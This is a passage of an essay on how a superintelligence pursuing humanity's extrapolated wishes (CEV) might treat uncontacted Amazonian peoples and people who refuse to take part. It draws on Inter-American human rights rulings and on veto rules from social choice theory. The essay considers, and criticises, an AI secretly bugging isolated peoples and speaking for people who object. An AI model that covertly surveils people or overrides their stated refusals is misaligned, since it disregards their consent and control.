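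A superintelligence would presumably know that it was guessing, and could report a very wide range of uncertainty with its estimate. Reporting that uncertainty would be more honest than casting a confident vote, as a language model does when told to, but it would not supply the missing wish.

The machine could also start from Amazonian Indigenous peoples, or from people who made contact in the past 30 years, instead of from humanity as a whole. Either group would surely be a better comparison. Suppose that 95 percent of humanity, 80 percent of Amazonian Indigenous peoples and 60 percent of recently contacted people supported the release. With *w* at 0, the machine would simply report the figure for the group it started from. When almost nothing is known about a people, whoever chooses the comparison group largely determines the answer.

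In Chen and colleagues' model, people choose how much to reveal about what they want. Those whose wishes are close to the general view don't bother, because the machine's guess about them is already roughly right, while those who differ a lot have reason to make the effort. Someone who says nothing is therefore quite likely to want what most people want. It would be a bad mistake to assume the same of isolated peoples, who might want something very different from the machine's guess but have no way to correct it.

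### Surveillance as the price of a model

The obvious remedy is for the AI to learn more about them. Satellite images of gardens and houses reveal very little about what people think, so the AI would probably have to listen to them. It could hide microphones in the trees, work out a language that few or no outsiders speak, and follow their conversations for years. The full brain readout that Yudkowsky mentions would need some kind of scanner near or inside people's heads.

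A capable enough AI might do all this without anyone noticing or falling ill. Whether that would respect the no-contact principle depends on how the principle is defined. It exists to protect people from disease and violence, which a hidden microphone does not bring. But it also lets isolated peoples decide what dealings they have with outsiders, and secret listening takes that decision away from them.

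The machine could first try to predict whether these peoples would agree to strangers living unseen among them and listening to everything they say. Its existing evidence is mostly about people who hide, flee and put up barriers when strangers approach, so a cautious prediction is that they would object. This requires much less extrapolation than predicting their opinions about superintelligence. Their refusal to supply the data for predicting their other views is therefore one of the few things the machine could predict about them with some confidence.

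A supporter of surveillance can answer that uncontacted peoples avoid strangers because strangers have brought guns and measles, and that they might not mind a listener who brought neither. That is possible, but it is a guess about what they would want if they were informed, and the surveillance was supposed to replace such guesses.

Without anyone entering the forest, the machine could study related languages, the testimony of people who made contact recently, and what neighbours have seen over the years. These would raise *w* above zero. But people who came out may differ from those who stayed. Wamaxuá Awá remained with outsiders and his brothers went back, so a model built from his testimony might describe his brothers badly.

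Too much data also creates a problem. Readers often asked Yudkowsky what would happen if the machine could predict people only by simulating them in such detail that the simulations became people themselves. He replied that a rule against conscious simulations might limit how accurately the machine could predict individuals and might bias the results, and he left the problem open. If the machine built a conscious copy of Fred and put it through fifty years of schooling to see what it came to want, it would be forcing contact on someone exactly like Fred to avoid forcing it on him.

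### Modelling someone who objects

Ruth, the invented refuser, poses the opposite problem. She has sent emails for 20 years and owns a phone, so the AI could already build a good model of her. It might predict her opinion of the mosquitoes more accurately than her husband could. She objects to the AI making that prediction and using it in her name, even if the prediction is accurate.

More accuracy does not answer that objection and might make it worse. About 27 percent of the Aarau voters fitted the profile of people who might abstain because they distrust institutions. An AI that voted in their place might bring the result closer to what the town wanted, but someone who abstains out of distrust has some reason to be alarmed if the institution votes for her anyway. Most of the volunteers in Anthis and colleagues' study would also rather speak for themselves than have an agent do it, even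 though they had no principled objection to AI that we know of.

A forecast for 8 billion people can easily leave Ruth out, because her absence changes nothing measurable. Leaving her out of the models of people close to her is harder. An extrapolated version of Ruth's sister would not grow up the same way without Ruth, so the machine has to model, at least roughly, how Ruth would talk and argue with her sister.

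One compromise is to let the machine represent Ruth only as her sister knows her, and to build nothing from Ruth's own messages, records or brain. This would make the sister's model slightly worse. Ruth might still dislike it, but she cannot reasonably demand that other people forget her. She has much stronger grounds to object to a model built from her private data, and to any use of that model to state her wishes. Yudkowsky's clause that lets people choose which of their desires to include would not protect her from being modelled this way, since the machine may have to model her before it can apply the clause.

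The difficulty hardly arises with isolated peoples. They have few ties to outsiders, so the machine could leave them out of its model and still predict nearly everyone else as well as before.

### Fred and the mosquitoes

Suppose Fred lives in a forest that the mosquitoes from the malaria release will reach, and the AI has to work out whether he would want the release. It starts with his wish that his children not die of fever, which it can be fairly sure he has. This is a strong, unmuddled wish at short distance.

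Next the machine has to predict whether Fred would want the fevers ended this way. The imagined Fred learns that mosquitoes carry the disease, whatever his people now believe about its cause. He learns that outsiders can change the insects to stop them carrying it, that the change will spread and may be irreversible, that the forecast could be wrong, and that a machine will decide. With each lesson the wish becomes more distant and the spread of possible answers grows. His answer may also depend on whether he heard about the medicine or the massacres first.

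What Fred would want may also be muddled. He might be furious if the release goes ahead and strangers alter the animals of his forest without telling him. But he might be just as furious if it doesn't, and he later finds out that they could have saved his daughter.

The machine would probably infer that Fred has one clear wish, for healthy children, and a faint and uncertain one about the mosquitoes. The clear wish is a reason for the release only if the release works, and the machine could not learn from it whether Fred accepts the means. Nearly every parent on Earth shares that wish, so the decision would rest on the forecast of whether the release would work and on what everyone else wanted. Fred would be counted, but the machine would very likely do what it would have done without him.

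CEV gives a predicted "no" more weight than a predicted "yes". This would help Fred if there were some reason to expect him to object, but the machine has too little information about him to predict with any confidence whether he would.

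## How has the law treated silence as refusal, and has it worked?

A government planning an oil field near an isolated people knows little more about what those people want than a superintelligence would. Over the past 40 years, several South American governments and the international bodies that oversee them have by default treated such peoples' silence as a no. This works much like a standing veto, because nobody has to object and the block lasts until the people themselves come forward.

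### From seeking contact to avoiding it

For most of the twentieth century, Brazil's government went looking for isolated peoples. Its agents hung machetes and pots in the forest, waited for someone to take them, and slowly drew the group into contact, often to clear the way for a road. In 1987 a group of these agents persuaded Funai to stop. One of them was Sydney Possuelo, who had seen Arara people die despite his doctors and helicopter. Funai now locates isolated groups, guards the land around them, and approaches them only in an emergency.

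The no-contact principle treats isolated peoples' silence as refusal but leaves them free to initiate contact themselves. It reached international law through a 2006 seminar in Bolivia, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors human rights for the Organization of American States. A UN forum on Indigenous issues then asked the UN human rights office for guidelines, and the office published the final version in 2012.

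The guidelines describe isolation as one way for a people to exercise self-determination, and add that the people may later change its mind. They call for two zones. Nobody may enter the inner zone, which covers all the land the people uses or travels through, even where it has no settlement. In the buffer zone around it, governments limit access and businesses must put up barriers against accidental encounters.

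Article XXVI of the American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives isolated peoples a right "to remain in that condition and to live freely". Negotiators agreed on the wording in 2005, but the Organization of American States did not adopt the Declaration until 2016. Neither the Declaration nor the guidelines is a treaty, so a government could treat both as advice.

### How silence becomes a refusal

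Before a government approves a mine or a dam on Indigenous land, it normally has to consult the people who live there and seek their free, prior and informed consent. Consulting an isolated people could force contact on them and so violate the self-determination that consultation is supposed to protect. In its 2013 report, the Commission thought that being unable to consult these peoples made protecting them more important, and it did not conclude that governments could go ahead without their consent.

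The Commission judges whether an isolated people consents to outsiders on its land mainly by the people's "manifest rejection" of outsiders there and its decision to remain isolated. Officials can often establish both from a distance, using crossed spears, abandoned camps and the testimony of neighbours.

This test avoids most of the difficulties of extrapolation because its question is narrow. Both the question and the evidence are about how people respond to visitors, so nobody has to predict what Fred, Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer, would think after years of schooling.

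Survival International's formula, "no contact means no consent", is stronger. If outsiders knew a people only from a few abandoned huts and had never seen its members turn a visitor away, the Commission's first fact would be missing. Under Survival's formula, a logging company would still have to stay out, because it has no consent and cannot get any. The formula also gives a government that wants the timber less room to argue about what a spear on a path means. Taken literally, though, it would block helpful acts as well as harmful ones.

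Under either formula, a government can still deny that anyone is there. In 2007 Peru's president, Alan García, wrote that environmentalists had created the figure of the uncontacted native to oppose oil drilling.

The Commission does not treat all isolation as a choice. It discusses two Tolupan communities in Honduras, El Higuerito and El Hoyo, where people connected with the timber trade had driven residents out and burned some of their homes. The communities lived in what the Commission's informants called "semi-isolation", and Honduras had no rules for protecting them. The Commission attributes their situation to exclusion and says that a state that knows of such conditions must act to relieve them. Leaving these communities alone in the name of self-determination would have made the neglect worse.

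Peoples in initial contact have some dealings with outsiders but do not fully share their customs. The Commission says governments can consult them, as long as officials consider how these peoples may understand the process and let them decide how to conduct it.

The law also has a rule for people who could answer but choose not to. In a 2024 case about the U'wa people of Colombia, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that when a people boycotts a consultation the government has attempted in good faith, the boycott counts as disagreement with the project. The government has then met its duty to consult. This rule protects the people from having their absence read as consent. It would suit Ruth, the invented refuser, less well, because she asked the machine not to record her as a yes or a no.

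### The case against Ecuador

The Court's first judgment on isolated peoples was *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane vs. Ecuador* (2024), released in March 2025. Murcia Riaño (2025) notes in *Pueblos indígenas. Aislamiento voluntario* that the region's human rights bodies had until then dealt with such peoples through urgent protective orders, resolutions and reports.

Ecuador had strong protections on paper. In 1999 it declared an "intangible zone" for the Tagaeri and Taromenane, closed forever to extraction. The decree gave officials 120 days to draw the boundary, but they took until 2007, when they also added a 10-kilometre buffer. The zone now covers 8,185 square kilometres. Ecuador's 2008 constitution bans all extraction on isolated peoples' land, but another article lets the National Assembly lift the ban on extraction in protected areas and intangible zones by declaring a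 project in the national interest. In 2013 the Assembly used that article for oil blocks 31 and 43. It barred drilling in the intangible zone but allowed it in the buffer.

The boundary also gave companies an argument for not accounting for isolated people outside it. In January 2010 the environment ministry reported that the Armadillo oil field, outside the zone, had more signs of isolated people than anywhere else. When the ministry asked for an audit that covered these people, the company replied that it didn't need one because the field lay outside both the zone and the buffer. The next year the government invited bids for the field.

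The Court accepted that nobody could consult the Tagaeri and Taromenane, and replaced consultation with another duty. In any project or decision that may affect isolated peoples, a government must take account of their choice to stay isolated, apply the precautionary principle, and keep its measures proportionate to the likely effect on their way of life. Under the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm, and the Court said that here the harm would be contact.

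Ecuador had failed to meet this standard. It ignored sightings of isolated people when it opened the two blocks, and its rules for oil crews explained what to do after an encounter, which is too late for precaution. It had also let illegal loggers keep entering the zone. But the judges did not find that Ecuador had falsified the 2013 maps, which no longer showed isolated groups in the oil fields. The groups move and new sightings might explain the change, but the Court had no evidence to settle the matter.

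The Commission and some petitioners wanted the land registered in the isolated peoples' names, but the Court refused. A title needs an owner, and no outsider knows how these peoples divide themselves or who may act for them. Registration might also have turned the zone into ordinary private land with weaker protection.

### Where the judges disagreed

Five of the seven judges found that Ecuador had violated the peoples' rights to collective property and self-determination. The vote on the right to life was four to three. It concerned the Waorani revenge attack of 2013, which killed between 30 and 50 people, according to the Court. Officials visited the area in the 25 days between the spearing of the two elders and the attack, but took no concrete action. The majority held that Ecuador knew an attack was imminent and could have acted to stop it.

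The Court could not ask isolated people how roads and noise affected them, so it relied on the experience of neighbouring peoples. Judge Nancy Hernández López objected that this was unsafe without anthropological studies showing that the two ways of life were alike, especially as some of the neighbours were the isolated peoples' rivals. Her warning about proxies is fair, but her standard of proof would be hard to meet without going closer to the isolated peoples.

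Judge Humberto Sierra Porto thought the majority had misused precaution by taking it from non-binding guidelines and condemning Ecuador for the effects of drilling that never took place. He wrote that their reasoning, carried far enough, could forbid drilling anywhere in the country where an isolated group might one day appear. That last point has some force, but his claim about drilling doesn't, because Ecuador had been pumping oil from Block 43 since 2016, and even Hernández's dissent cites official records of 18 leaks and similar incidents there by 2020.

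The third dissenter, Judge Patricia Pérez Goldberg, said the majority had not explained how precaution, which the Court had previously applied to life, bodily integrity and health, could also protect property and self-determination. The Ecuadorian lawyer Juan Auz, in *The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle*, calls the ruling a bold step. He says the European Court of Human Rights has used precaution to lower the level of risk that claimants must show, while the Inter-American Court treated it as a duty that a government can breach. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Precaution as Obligation?* (2025), he concedes that Pérez Goldberg's complaint is partly reasonable.

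If somebody must prove harm, isolated peoples will usually lose, because they cannot testify and the evidence is in a forest that nobody may enter. Under the majority's rule, the government instead has to show what it did to avoid contact.

### What Ecuador had to do

All seven judges ordered Ecuador to carry out the 2023 Yasuní referendum. They gave it a year to take every step needed to end drilling in Block 43, with a plan to remove the equipment from the buffer. They did not say whether a national vote was a proper way to decide a question affecting Indigenous peoples. According to Inside Climate News, Ecuador must also keep any expansion or renewal of oil operations from affecting isolated peoples.

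The human rights court ordered Ecuador to set up a commission, with Waorani members, to report on sightings every two years. If the commission confirms that isolated people have been living outside the intangible zone for more than two years, it will recommend new boundaries to the government. Mongabay's *Ecuador must improve conditions for uncontacted Indigenous communities, human rights court rules* (2025) reported that the zone must grow, which overstates the order.

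The judges also found that Ecuador had no clear legal procedure for challenging the zone's boundaries, and told it to create one that others could use on isolated peoples' behalf. Without such a procedure, a government could ignore the veto and nobody could take it to court.

### Two girls whom officials could have asked

During the 2013 revenge attack, the killers took two sisters, aged about six and two, and gave them to two different Waorani families. The Court calls the girls C. and D. to protect their identities. It concluded that returning them to the forest would have endangered both them and the people they rejoined. Because the girls were no longer isolated, the reason for not consulting them no longer applied.

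But hardly anyone did ask. That November officials took C. from her new village to a hospital, though accounts differ on why. Two days later the council of the Waorani organisation NAWE met to discuss her future. Penti Baihua, who had told Survival that his community never left spears as an invitation, happened to be in town and attended uninvited. He agreed to take her, at first for 30 days. A helicopter flew her to his village, Bameno, and she stayed there for years, although the government never expressly decided that she should. D. grew up elsewhere, registered as the daughter of one of the men accused of the attack. The Court's summary mentions only one meeting between the sisters, in 2019.

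The Court found that C. was old enough at six for officials to hear her opinion about where she lived, and that they should have asked D. for hers as she grew older. When C. became pregnant in 2021, health workers took a blood sample without her consent, and the Court's own staff had to mediate a birth plan that suited her. C. was an adult by the time of the judgment, and the Court ordered Ecuador to ask her whether she wanted to remain in its witness protection programme. It also ordered Ecuador to ask both sisters whether they wanted to rebuild their relationship.

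The people speaking for isolated groups in this case also disagreed with one another. C.'s lawyers asked the Court to remove the legal provisions that made NAWE an authority and landowner, while other petitioners wanted land titles for both the Waorani and the isolated groups.

### Has the protected land held?

Ecuador's compliance has been poor. Within days of the ruling, the Indigenous confederation Conaie demanded that the government obey it within a year, Primicias reported in *Conaie llama a respetar voluntad de pueblos Tagaeri y Taromename a aislarse* (2025). When the year ended in March 2026, most of Block 43's wells were still open. The Court's list of outstanding measures, *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane Vs. Ecuador*, begins with the investigations into massacres of isolated people in 2003 and 2006. In 2025 the government also merged the environment ministry, which had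 tried to suspend work at Armadillo, into the energy ministry.

Brazil's Massaco territory is the best example of protection that has lasted. Brazil set it aside for an uncontacted people in 1998, and the Court counts three more territories set aside since then solely for isolated peoples. Funai keeps a base at Massaco, and the people themselves deter intruders with buried stakes. Officials estimate that the population has at least doubled since the early 1990s, to perhaps 200 or 250. The territory's remoteness may also have helped, so the growth doesn't prove that the policy worked.

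The Yanomami territory, where several isolated groups live, has full legal recognition, but around 20,000 illegal gold miners still entered it. The government declared a health emergency there in January 2023 and has since driven out most of the miners. Other isolated groups depend on land protected by temporary orders, which lapse unless Funai renews them. One of these areas, Ituna-Itatá, lost more forest in 2019 than any other Indigenous land in Brazil. In 2022, a Supreme Court judge required the government to keep renewing the orders until it settles the areas' boundaries.

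In 2023, Brazil's Congress passed a bill that would have weakened this principle by allowing contact with isolated peoples for state projects of "public utility". President Lula vetoed the clause, and Congress let that veto stand while overriding most of his others. But it restored a rule limiting land claims to places that Indigenous people occupied or were disputing in October 1988. An isolated people could hardly prove that they met this condition. The Supreme Court struck the rule down in December 2025, days after the Senate had voted to write it into the constitution.

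Peru's 2006 law on isolated peoples makes their reserves untouchable but lets the state exploit a resource there if it declares a public necessity. In September 2025 a government commission voted against creating the Yavarí Mirim reserve, which Indigenous organisations had sought for more than 20 years. Some Mashco Piro live outside their reserve, on land where Peru has granted logging concessions, and in 2024 they killed at least two loggers with arrows. Colombia, by contrast, recognised a territory of about a million hectares for the isolated Yuri and Passé in 2025.

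No one has compared protected and unprotected groups in a way that isolates the law's effect, but the cases suggest that a legal veto works where someone guards the boundary and the government doesn't badly want what is inside it. Isolated peoples can enforce the veto themselves against a few loggers, at great risk, but not against a government ministry.

### What the veto covers

In practice the veto covers entry to isolated peoples' land, resource extraction there, and some activities close to the boundary. The Court allows exceptions if the law states them clearly and they serve either to better protect the people's rights or to deal with an exceptional emergency.

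The Court's phrase about any project or decision that may affect them could apply much more widely. But it arose in a case about boundaries, oil and intruders, and no court has used it to block a distant decision that changes the climate or the world economy. Such decisions still affect isolated peoples. The Amazon's record droughts of 2023 and 2024, which scientists attributed mainly to climate change, extended into reserves. When distant buyers push up the price of gold, thousands of miners can move into the Yanomami's forest.

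The malaria release falls between these cases. No stranger would enter the forest, so neither of the Commission's two facts applies directly. The mosquitoes also would not cause contact, the irreversible harm that the Court had in mind. But the release would be deliberate and hard to undo. Its opponents could cite the duty of precaution in court, and its defenders could cite the exception for protecting the people's own rights, which include health and life.

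## What would a standing veto do to a superintelligence's mandate?

A superintelligence would affect isolated peoples in many ways without entering their land, so someone who takes the no-contact principle seriously might want to give them a wider veto than the law does. The superintelligence would then need these peoples' consent to anything that affected them.

### A veto over everything

If an isolated people's silence counts as a veto, any proposal that affects them stays blocked, because nobody can tell them about it. Even distant decisions can affect their forest, so a superintelligence could do very little on a large scale without affecting them. It might still be free to settle a contract dispute in Osaka, but it could do few of the things people would build a superintelligence for.

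It would not help much if these peoples could answer. Suppose that each of the 196 peoples and groups in Survival International's survey objects to any given proposal with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. The chance that none of them objects is

0.99^196 ≈ 0.14

so about 14 percent of proposals would pass. If each people objected 5 percent of the time, about 1 proposal in 23,000 would pass. For half of all proposals to pass, each people could object to no more than about one in 280.

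The weak assumption here is that the peoples would object independently of one another. Peoples with similar histories would probably object to similar things, and if all 196 always gave the same answer, 99 percent of proposals would pass at the lower rate of objection. But a veto for every human being would be unworkable under almost any assumption. If 8 billion people each objected, independently, to one proposal in a billion, each proposal would draw eight objections on average, and only about one in 3,000 would pass.

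### Blocked, compared with what?

A veto's effect depends on its baseline. For isolated peoples, that baseline might be today's world, the world as it would have developed without the AI, or a forest that outsiders leave untouched.

If the baseline is today's world, blocking the mosquito release means malaria goes on killing around 600,000 people a year. That world also keeps changing as miners move, rivers dry up, and governments redraw reserves. A superintelligence would have to intervene far more to prevent those changes than to release the mosquitoes.

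The world without the AI is a more natural comparison, but the AI would have to predict a history that never happens. Health ministries might have released much the same mosquitoes in 2045 without its help. If so, the AI would only be bringing forward something isolated peoples would have faced anyway, and it is unclear whether they should have a veto over the date.

A world in which the project is stopped may not be safe either. Yudkowsky writes that if the programmers stop before the machine is irrevocably running, "humanity will be no worse off than before". But in the same essay he warns that Earth is "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", his picture of what a badly designed AI would do. If this warning is right, stopping a careful project still leaves humanity at risk from a careless one.

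Defenders of isolated peoples probably have an untouched forest in mind as the baseline. That baseline would require the superintelligence to act, since loggers and miners are already there and somebody would have to remove them. It also has an odd implication for malaria. Most researchers think the deadliest malaria parasite reached the Americas with the slave trade, so an untouched forest would not have it. Using modified mosquitoes to end malaria would therefore bring the forest closer to the baseline by removing the parasite, but also take it further away by adding the mosquitoes.

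We cannot infer the right baseline from the silence of isolated peoples, so whoever chooses the baseline decides much of what the veto does. *Voting by veto*, which the economist Dennis Mueller introduced in 1978, avoids giving the status quo the advantage of being the baseline. As *Computing the Proportional Veto Core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2021) describes it, each voter makes one proposal, and the status quo is added as another option. The voters then take turns striking off the remaining option they like least. With 100 voters there are 101 options and 100 strikes, so exactly one option survives, and no voter ends up with the option they like least.

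Under this procedure, people can strike off the status quo like any other option. But someone who says nothing proposes nothing and strikes nothing off, so the vote runs as if she did not exist. Isolated peoples therefore lose the protection they had when the status quo was privileged.

### A machine that listens for "no"

CEV's preference for caution is a milder bias against action than a standing veto. Yudkowsky proposes that the narrower an outcome is, the less consensus people need to avoid it and the more they need to bring it about.

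In his example, the machine predicts with 80 percent probability that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. That may be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. The same rule looks useful to isolated peoples when applied to a forest, because even a doubtful prediction that they would be horrified to lose something could be a substantial reason to protect it.

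Yudkowsky made the rule conditional in the same paper. He explains that he had confused a pleasant world for people to live in with the first program that asks humanity what it wants. Rules that favour "no" suit the pleasant world, but he would put them in the first program only if they did not "require unrealistic unanimity to leap to better meta-rules". A large enough majority could therefore rewrite the rule meant to make the AI take minorities into account.

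Arbital describes another protection, a parliamentary version of CEV in which a delegate can use most of her limited influence on the one matter she cares about. For example, few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence was meeting their needs, so a small minority that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. This could save an isolated people's forest from a project that few outsiders wanted, such as a minor road. It would do little to stop the malaria release, because billions of people would use their influence to support it.

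### A veto in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out in 1981 how much veto power a voting rule can give to groups according to their size. Ianovski and Kondratev state his *proportional veto* as

v(T) = ⌈m × |T| / n⌉ − 1

where *m* is the number of options, |*T*| is the number of people in the group *T*, *n* is the number of voters, and the half-brackets mean "round up". The result is the number of options that the group can strike off. Subtracting 1 ensures that all the voters together can strike off every option except one.

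Ianovski and Kondratev open with an example of 100 voters and three options. Sixty voters rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. Majority rule picks *a*, which the forty rank last. Under the proportional veto, the group of forty can veto ⌈3 × 40 / 100⌉ − 1 = 1 option, and it vetoes *a*. The group of sixty can also veto one, and it vetoes *c*. That leaves *b*. Ianovski and Kondratev don't think this is always the right result, since a president whom 60 percent of the public would rather replace may achieve little. But *a* would be a poor way to settle an armed conflict.

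Moulin proved that if groups have more veto power than is proportional to their size, they will sometimes veto every option between them. Giving each of 196 tiny peoples a veto would far exceed that limit.

The 10,000 isolated people in the Americas are 1 in 800,000 of humanity. With 800,000 options, the proportional veto formula gives them ⌈1⌉ − 1 = 0 vetoes, so they need at least 800,001 options to get one. A single people of 50 would need more than 160 million. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether to release the mosquitoes, a group gets a veto only if it includes more than half of all voters, so the proportional veto becomes ordinary majority rule.

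Someone could create 800,001 options by listing versions of the release that differ only by a few minutes in start time. The isolated peoples could then veto one, and the machine would choose the next.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to options that vary continuously, so that a group can exclude a share of the range equal to its share of the voters. Suppose the machine could spread the mosquitoes over any proportion of the world's malarial land, and isolated peoples wanted as little coverage as possible. They could rule out every plan that covered more than 99.999875 percent of that land.

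The proportional veto makes more sense for larger minorities. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) lists siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel as possible uses. *Policy Aggregation* (2024), by Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, applies the veto to choosing how an AI system should act. Dong and colleagues tested several rules on 319 cases in which people had judged AI answers to ethical prompts. In 50 of them, accepting whatever a majority approved let through an answer that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of veto power.

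All these rules also require blockers to say what they dislike. Ianovski and Kondratev use each voter's ranking of the options, and in Dong and colleagues' version voters cannot help block an option they approve of. An isolated people has supplied neither a ranking nor a disapproval, so it cannot block anything under the rules as written.

### Wishes about other people

Isolated peoples are too few for any protection that depends on numbers. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about what a superintelligence should aim at, proposes giving each person more influence over wishes that concern her. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) describes the flaw in the parliamentary version of CEV that led him to this idea. The delegates in that parliament must bargain as though one vote would be drawn at random at the end and carried out. The draw never takes place, but it is the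 baseline for their negotiation.

Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates vote for the worst punishment a superintelligence could devise. The other delegates have to treat that punishment as having a small but real chance of happening, and they will accept the certainty of a lesser one to avoid it. The lesser punishment could still be appalling, since it only has to be much better than the worst one.

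In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky conceded the point and gave numbers for it. Suppose that fanatics are 1 percent of the population and that their hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0 and hell is worth −100, the random draw is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to everybody else. They would do better with nothing at all, so the fanatics can demand the whole future in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random draw as a baseline. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, "is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV".

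Cederborg proposes that the machine count a wish about a person only if the wish shows concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it. Under this rule, the machine would ignore the fanatics' wishes about heretics. He offers it as one of many possible rules that give people influence over which wishes about them count, and he considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for a safe design.

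*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) extends the criticism to any AI that does what a group wants, because billions of other people will always outweigh Steve when the AI decides which wishes about him to adopt. A commenter on that essay replied that developers will probably first build AIs that follow instructions, because that is easier. This is a fair point about timing, and Arbital also reserves CEV for a later system, but the builders of that system would still have to decide what to do about Steve.

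Cederborg's rule would give Fred, the hunter-gatherer in Yudkowsky's essay, some protection. The machine would ignore a tourist's wish to photograph him unless Fred would approve. But many of the people most eager to contact isolated peoples are concerned for those peoples' well-being, at least as the outsiders see it. A missionary's wish to save Fred's soul might pass the test, and Walker and Hill's plan for controlled contact surely would. Requiring Fred's approval as well as concern for his well-being would exclude both, but the machine would then also have to ignore a doctor's wish to cure him unless it could predict that he would agree.

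The rule also misses wishes that harm Fred without being about him. A jeweller who wants cheap gold may never have thought about the Yanomami. The rule wouldn't block the malaria release either, since the people who want it either wish Fred well or aren't thinking of him.

### Land and bodies

A scoped veto would protect Fred from the jeweller as well, because it depends on what happens to his land and body, not on anyone's intentions. It would also block far fewer benefits than a veto over everything. About 95 percent of malaria deaths occur in Africa, where Survival International's survey found no isolated peoples, and the mosquitoes that carry malaria there are mostly different species from those in the Amazon. A machine bound by a scoped veto could start in Africa. For the Amazon, it could look for a method that stopped at reserve boundaries, perhaps using insects that died out after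 a few generations. Some people living near the reserves might die of malaria in the meantime.

The questioner in Yudkowsky's essay wanted something similar, an inalienable right for individuals over themselves. Yudkowsky expects humanity to write a bill of rights into the machine's successor fairly soon, but he won't write one himself because he thinks he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. People also affect one another without consent, for example through rivers, smoke and mosquitoes that cross boundaries, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could rule out all such effects and still leave human life recognisable.

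Scoped vetoes can also block something that everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that even the smallest protected sphere can conflict with the *Pareto principle*, the principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. One of his examples of a protected choice is whether a person sleeps on their back or their belly, which is nobody else's business even if a majority has strong views.

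The best-known illustration has two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Econlib gives their preferences as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Mr. Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Each man has the right to decide what he reads. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it himself, so he puts it down, and Lewd picks it up because he would rather read it than leave it unread. But both men would have preferred Prude to read it instead of Lewd. If society follows that shared preference, it gives the book to Prude, who has the right to put it down, and Lewd then has the right to pick it up again.

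Two neighbouring forest peoples could end up in the same position. Suppose the machine needs a station to breed its mosquitoes. The eastern people would prefer no station at all, but it distrusts its neighbours and would rather have the station on its own land than on theirs. The western people would prefer the station in the east, but would rather host it than have none. If each people decides for its own land, the east refuses the station and the west accepts it, so it is built in the west even though both would have preferred the east.

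The paradox arises only when people care about what happens in one another's sphere. Neighbouring peoples often do, and some have killed each other over it. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, Christian List finds that a version of the same paradox also arises under the republican idea of freedom, in which people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a remedy in 1974. Under his rule, which Karni (1976) sets out in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, a person's right lapses when using it would backfire. Prude has a right to choose "nobody reads it" over reading the book himself. But if he uses it, Lewd can use his own right to read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. Prude's right therefore lapses and he reads the book, which both men prefer to Lewd reading it. By the same reasoning,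 the eastern people would give up its veto and host the station.

Gibbard calls this waiving a right, but under his rule the waiver follows automatically from people's stated rankings. An isolated people has stated none, so its right might never lapse, even if they would gladly give it up. Or the machine could guess the missing rankings and cancel the people's control over its land based on those guesses. That would be worse than miscounting Fred's vote, because the veto was supposed to protect him from bad guesses.

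### A veto that its holder can sell

Ruth, the hypothetical refuser, can read a proposal, argue about it and change her mind. If she holds a standing veto, she can also lift it, so others have a reason to ask what she would accept in exchange.

Suppose the malaria release is worth $100 billion to everyone else, and two refusers must both agree to it. If each holds out for $60 billion, the release fails, even though there was a price at which everyone would have gained. Neither refuser has to be unusually greedy for this to happen, since each can block the release alone and so can plausibly ask for more than half of its value.

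Ruth would accept no payment. But the machine could not easily tell her from someone who uses the same words while waiting for a better offer, unless it looked inside her head, which she has forbidden. If refusers were known to collect large payments, many people would falsely claim to share Ruth's principles.

Karni used a story about a marriage to show a related weakness in Gibbard's rule. Edwin would most like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, and would rather stay single than marry the judge. If both tell the truth, Edwin uses his right not to marry and both stay single. But if Angelina pretends that she would rather marry the judge than stay single, Edwin's refusal would lead to the outcome he likes least, so he loses his right to refuse and has to marry her. He can bluff back by claiming that he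 would rather she married the judge than him, and then the result depends on who gives way. Karni doubts that a choice based on threats and cheating is just.

In 1652 a single deputy's veto broke up a session of the joint parliament of Poland and Lithuania. For more than a century afterward, any deputy could end a session this way and void everything it had passed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to use the veto. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws.

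Still, a veto is a weaker threat than the random draw in Cederborg's example. A veto holder can deny people the gains from a proposal but cannot make them worse off than the baseline, whereas the fanatics in that example could threaten everyone with hell.

Someone who can use a veto repeatedly can also steer the outcome. Yudkowsky sees this danger in the programmers' power to stop the project. He would let them reject a result and start again, but for at most three tries, which he calculates as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen results would give them four bits. With a veto over every proposal, Ruth could have more influence on the machine than almost anyone who voted, even though she wanted nothing to do with it.

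Isolated peoples can't negotiate over a veto, so nobody could use it to extort concessions from the rest of the world. For the same reason, nobody could offer them a deal they would have welcomed. If a ministry could lift the veto on their behalf, it could sell that permission, and oil companies would probably be the first to try to buy it.

### May one refuser forbid the machine?

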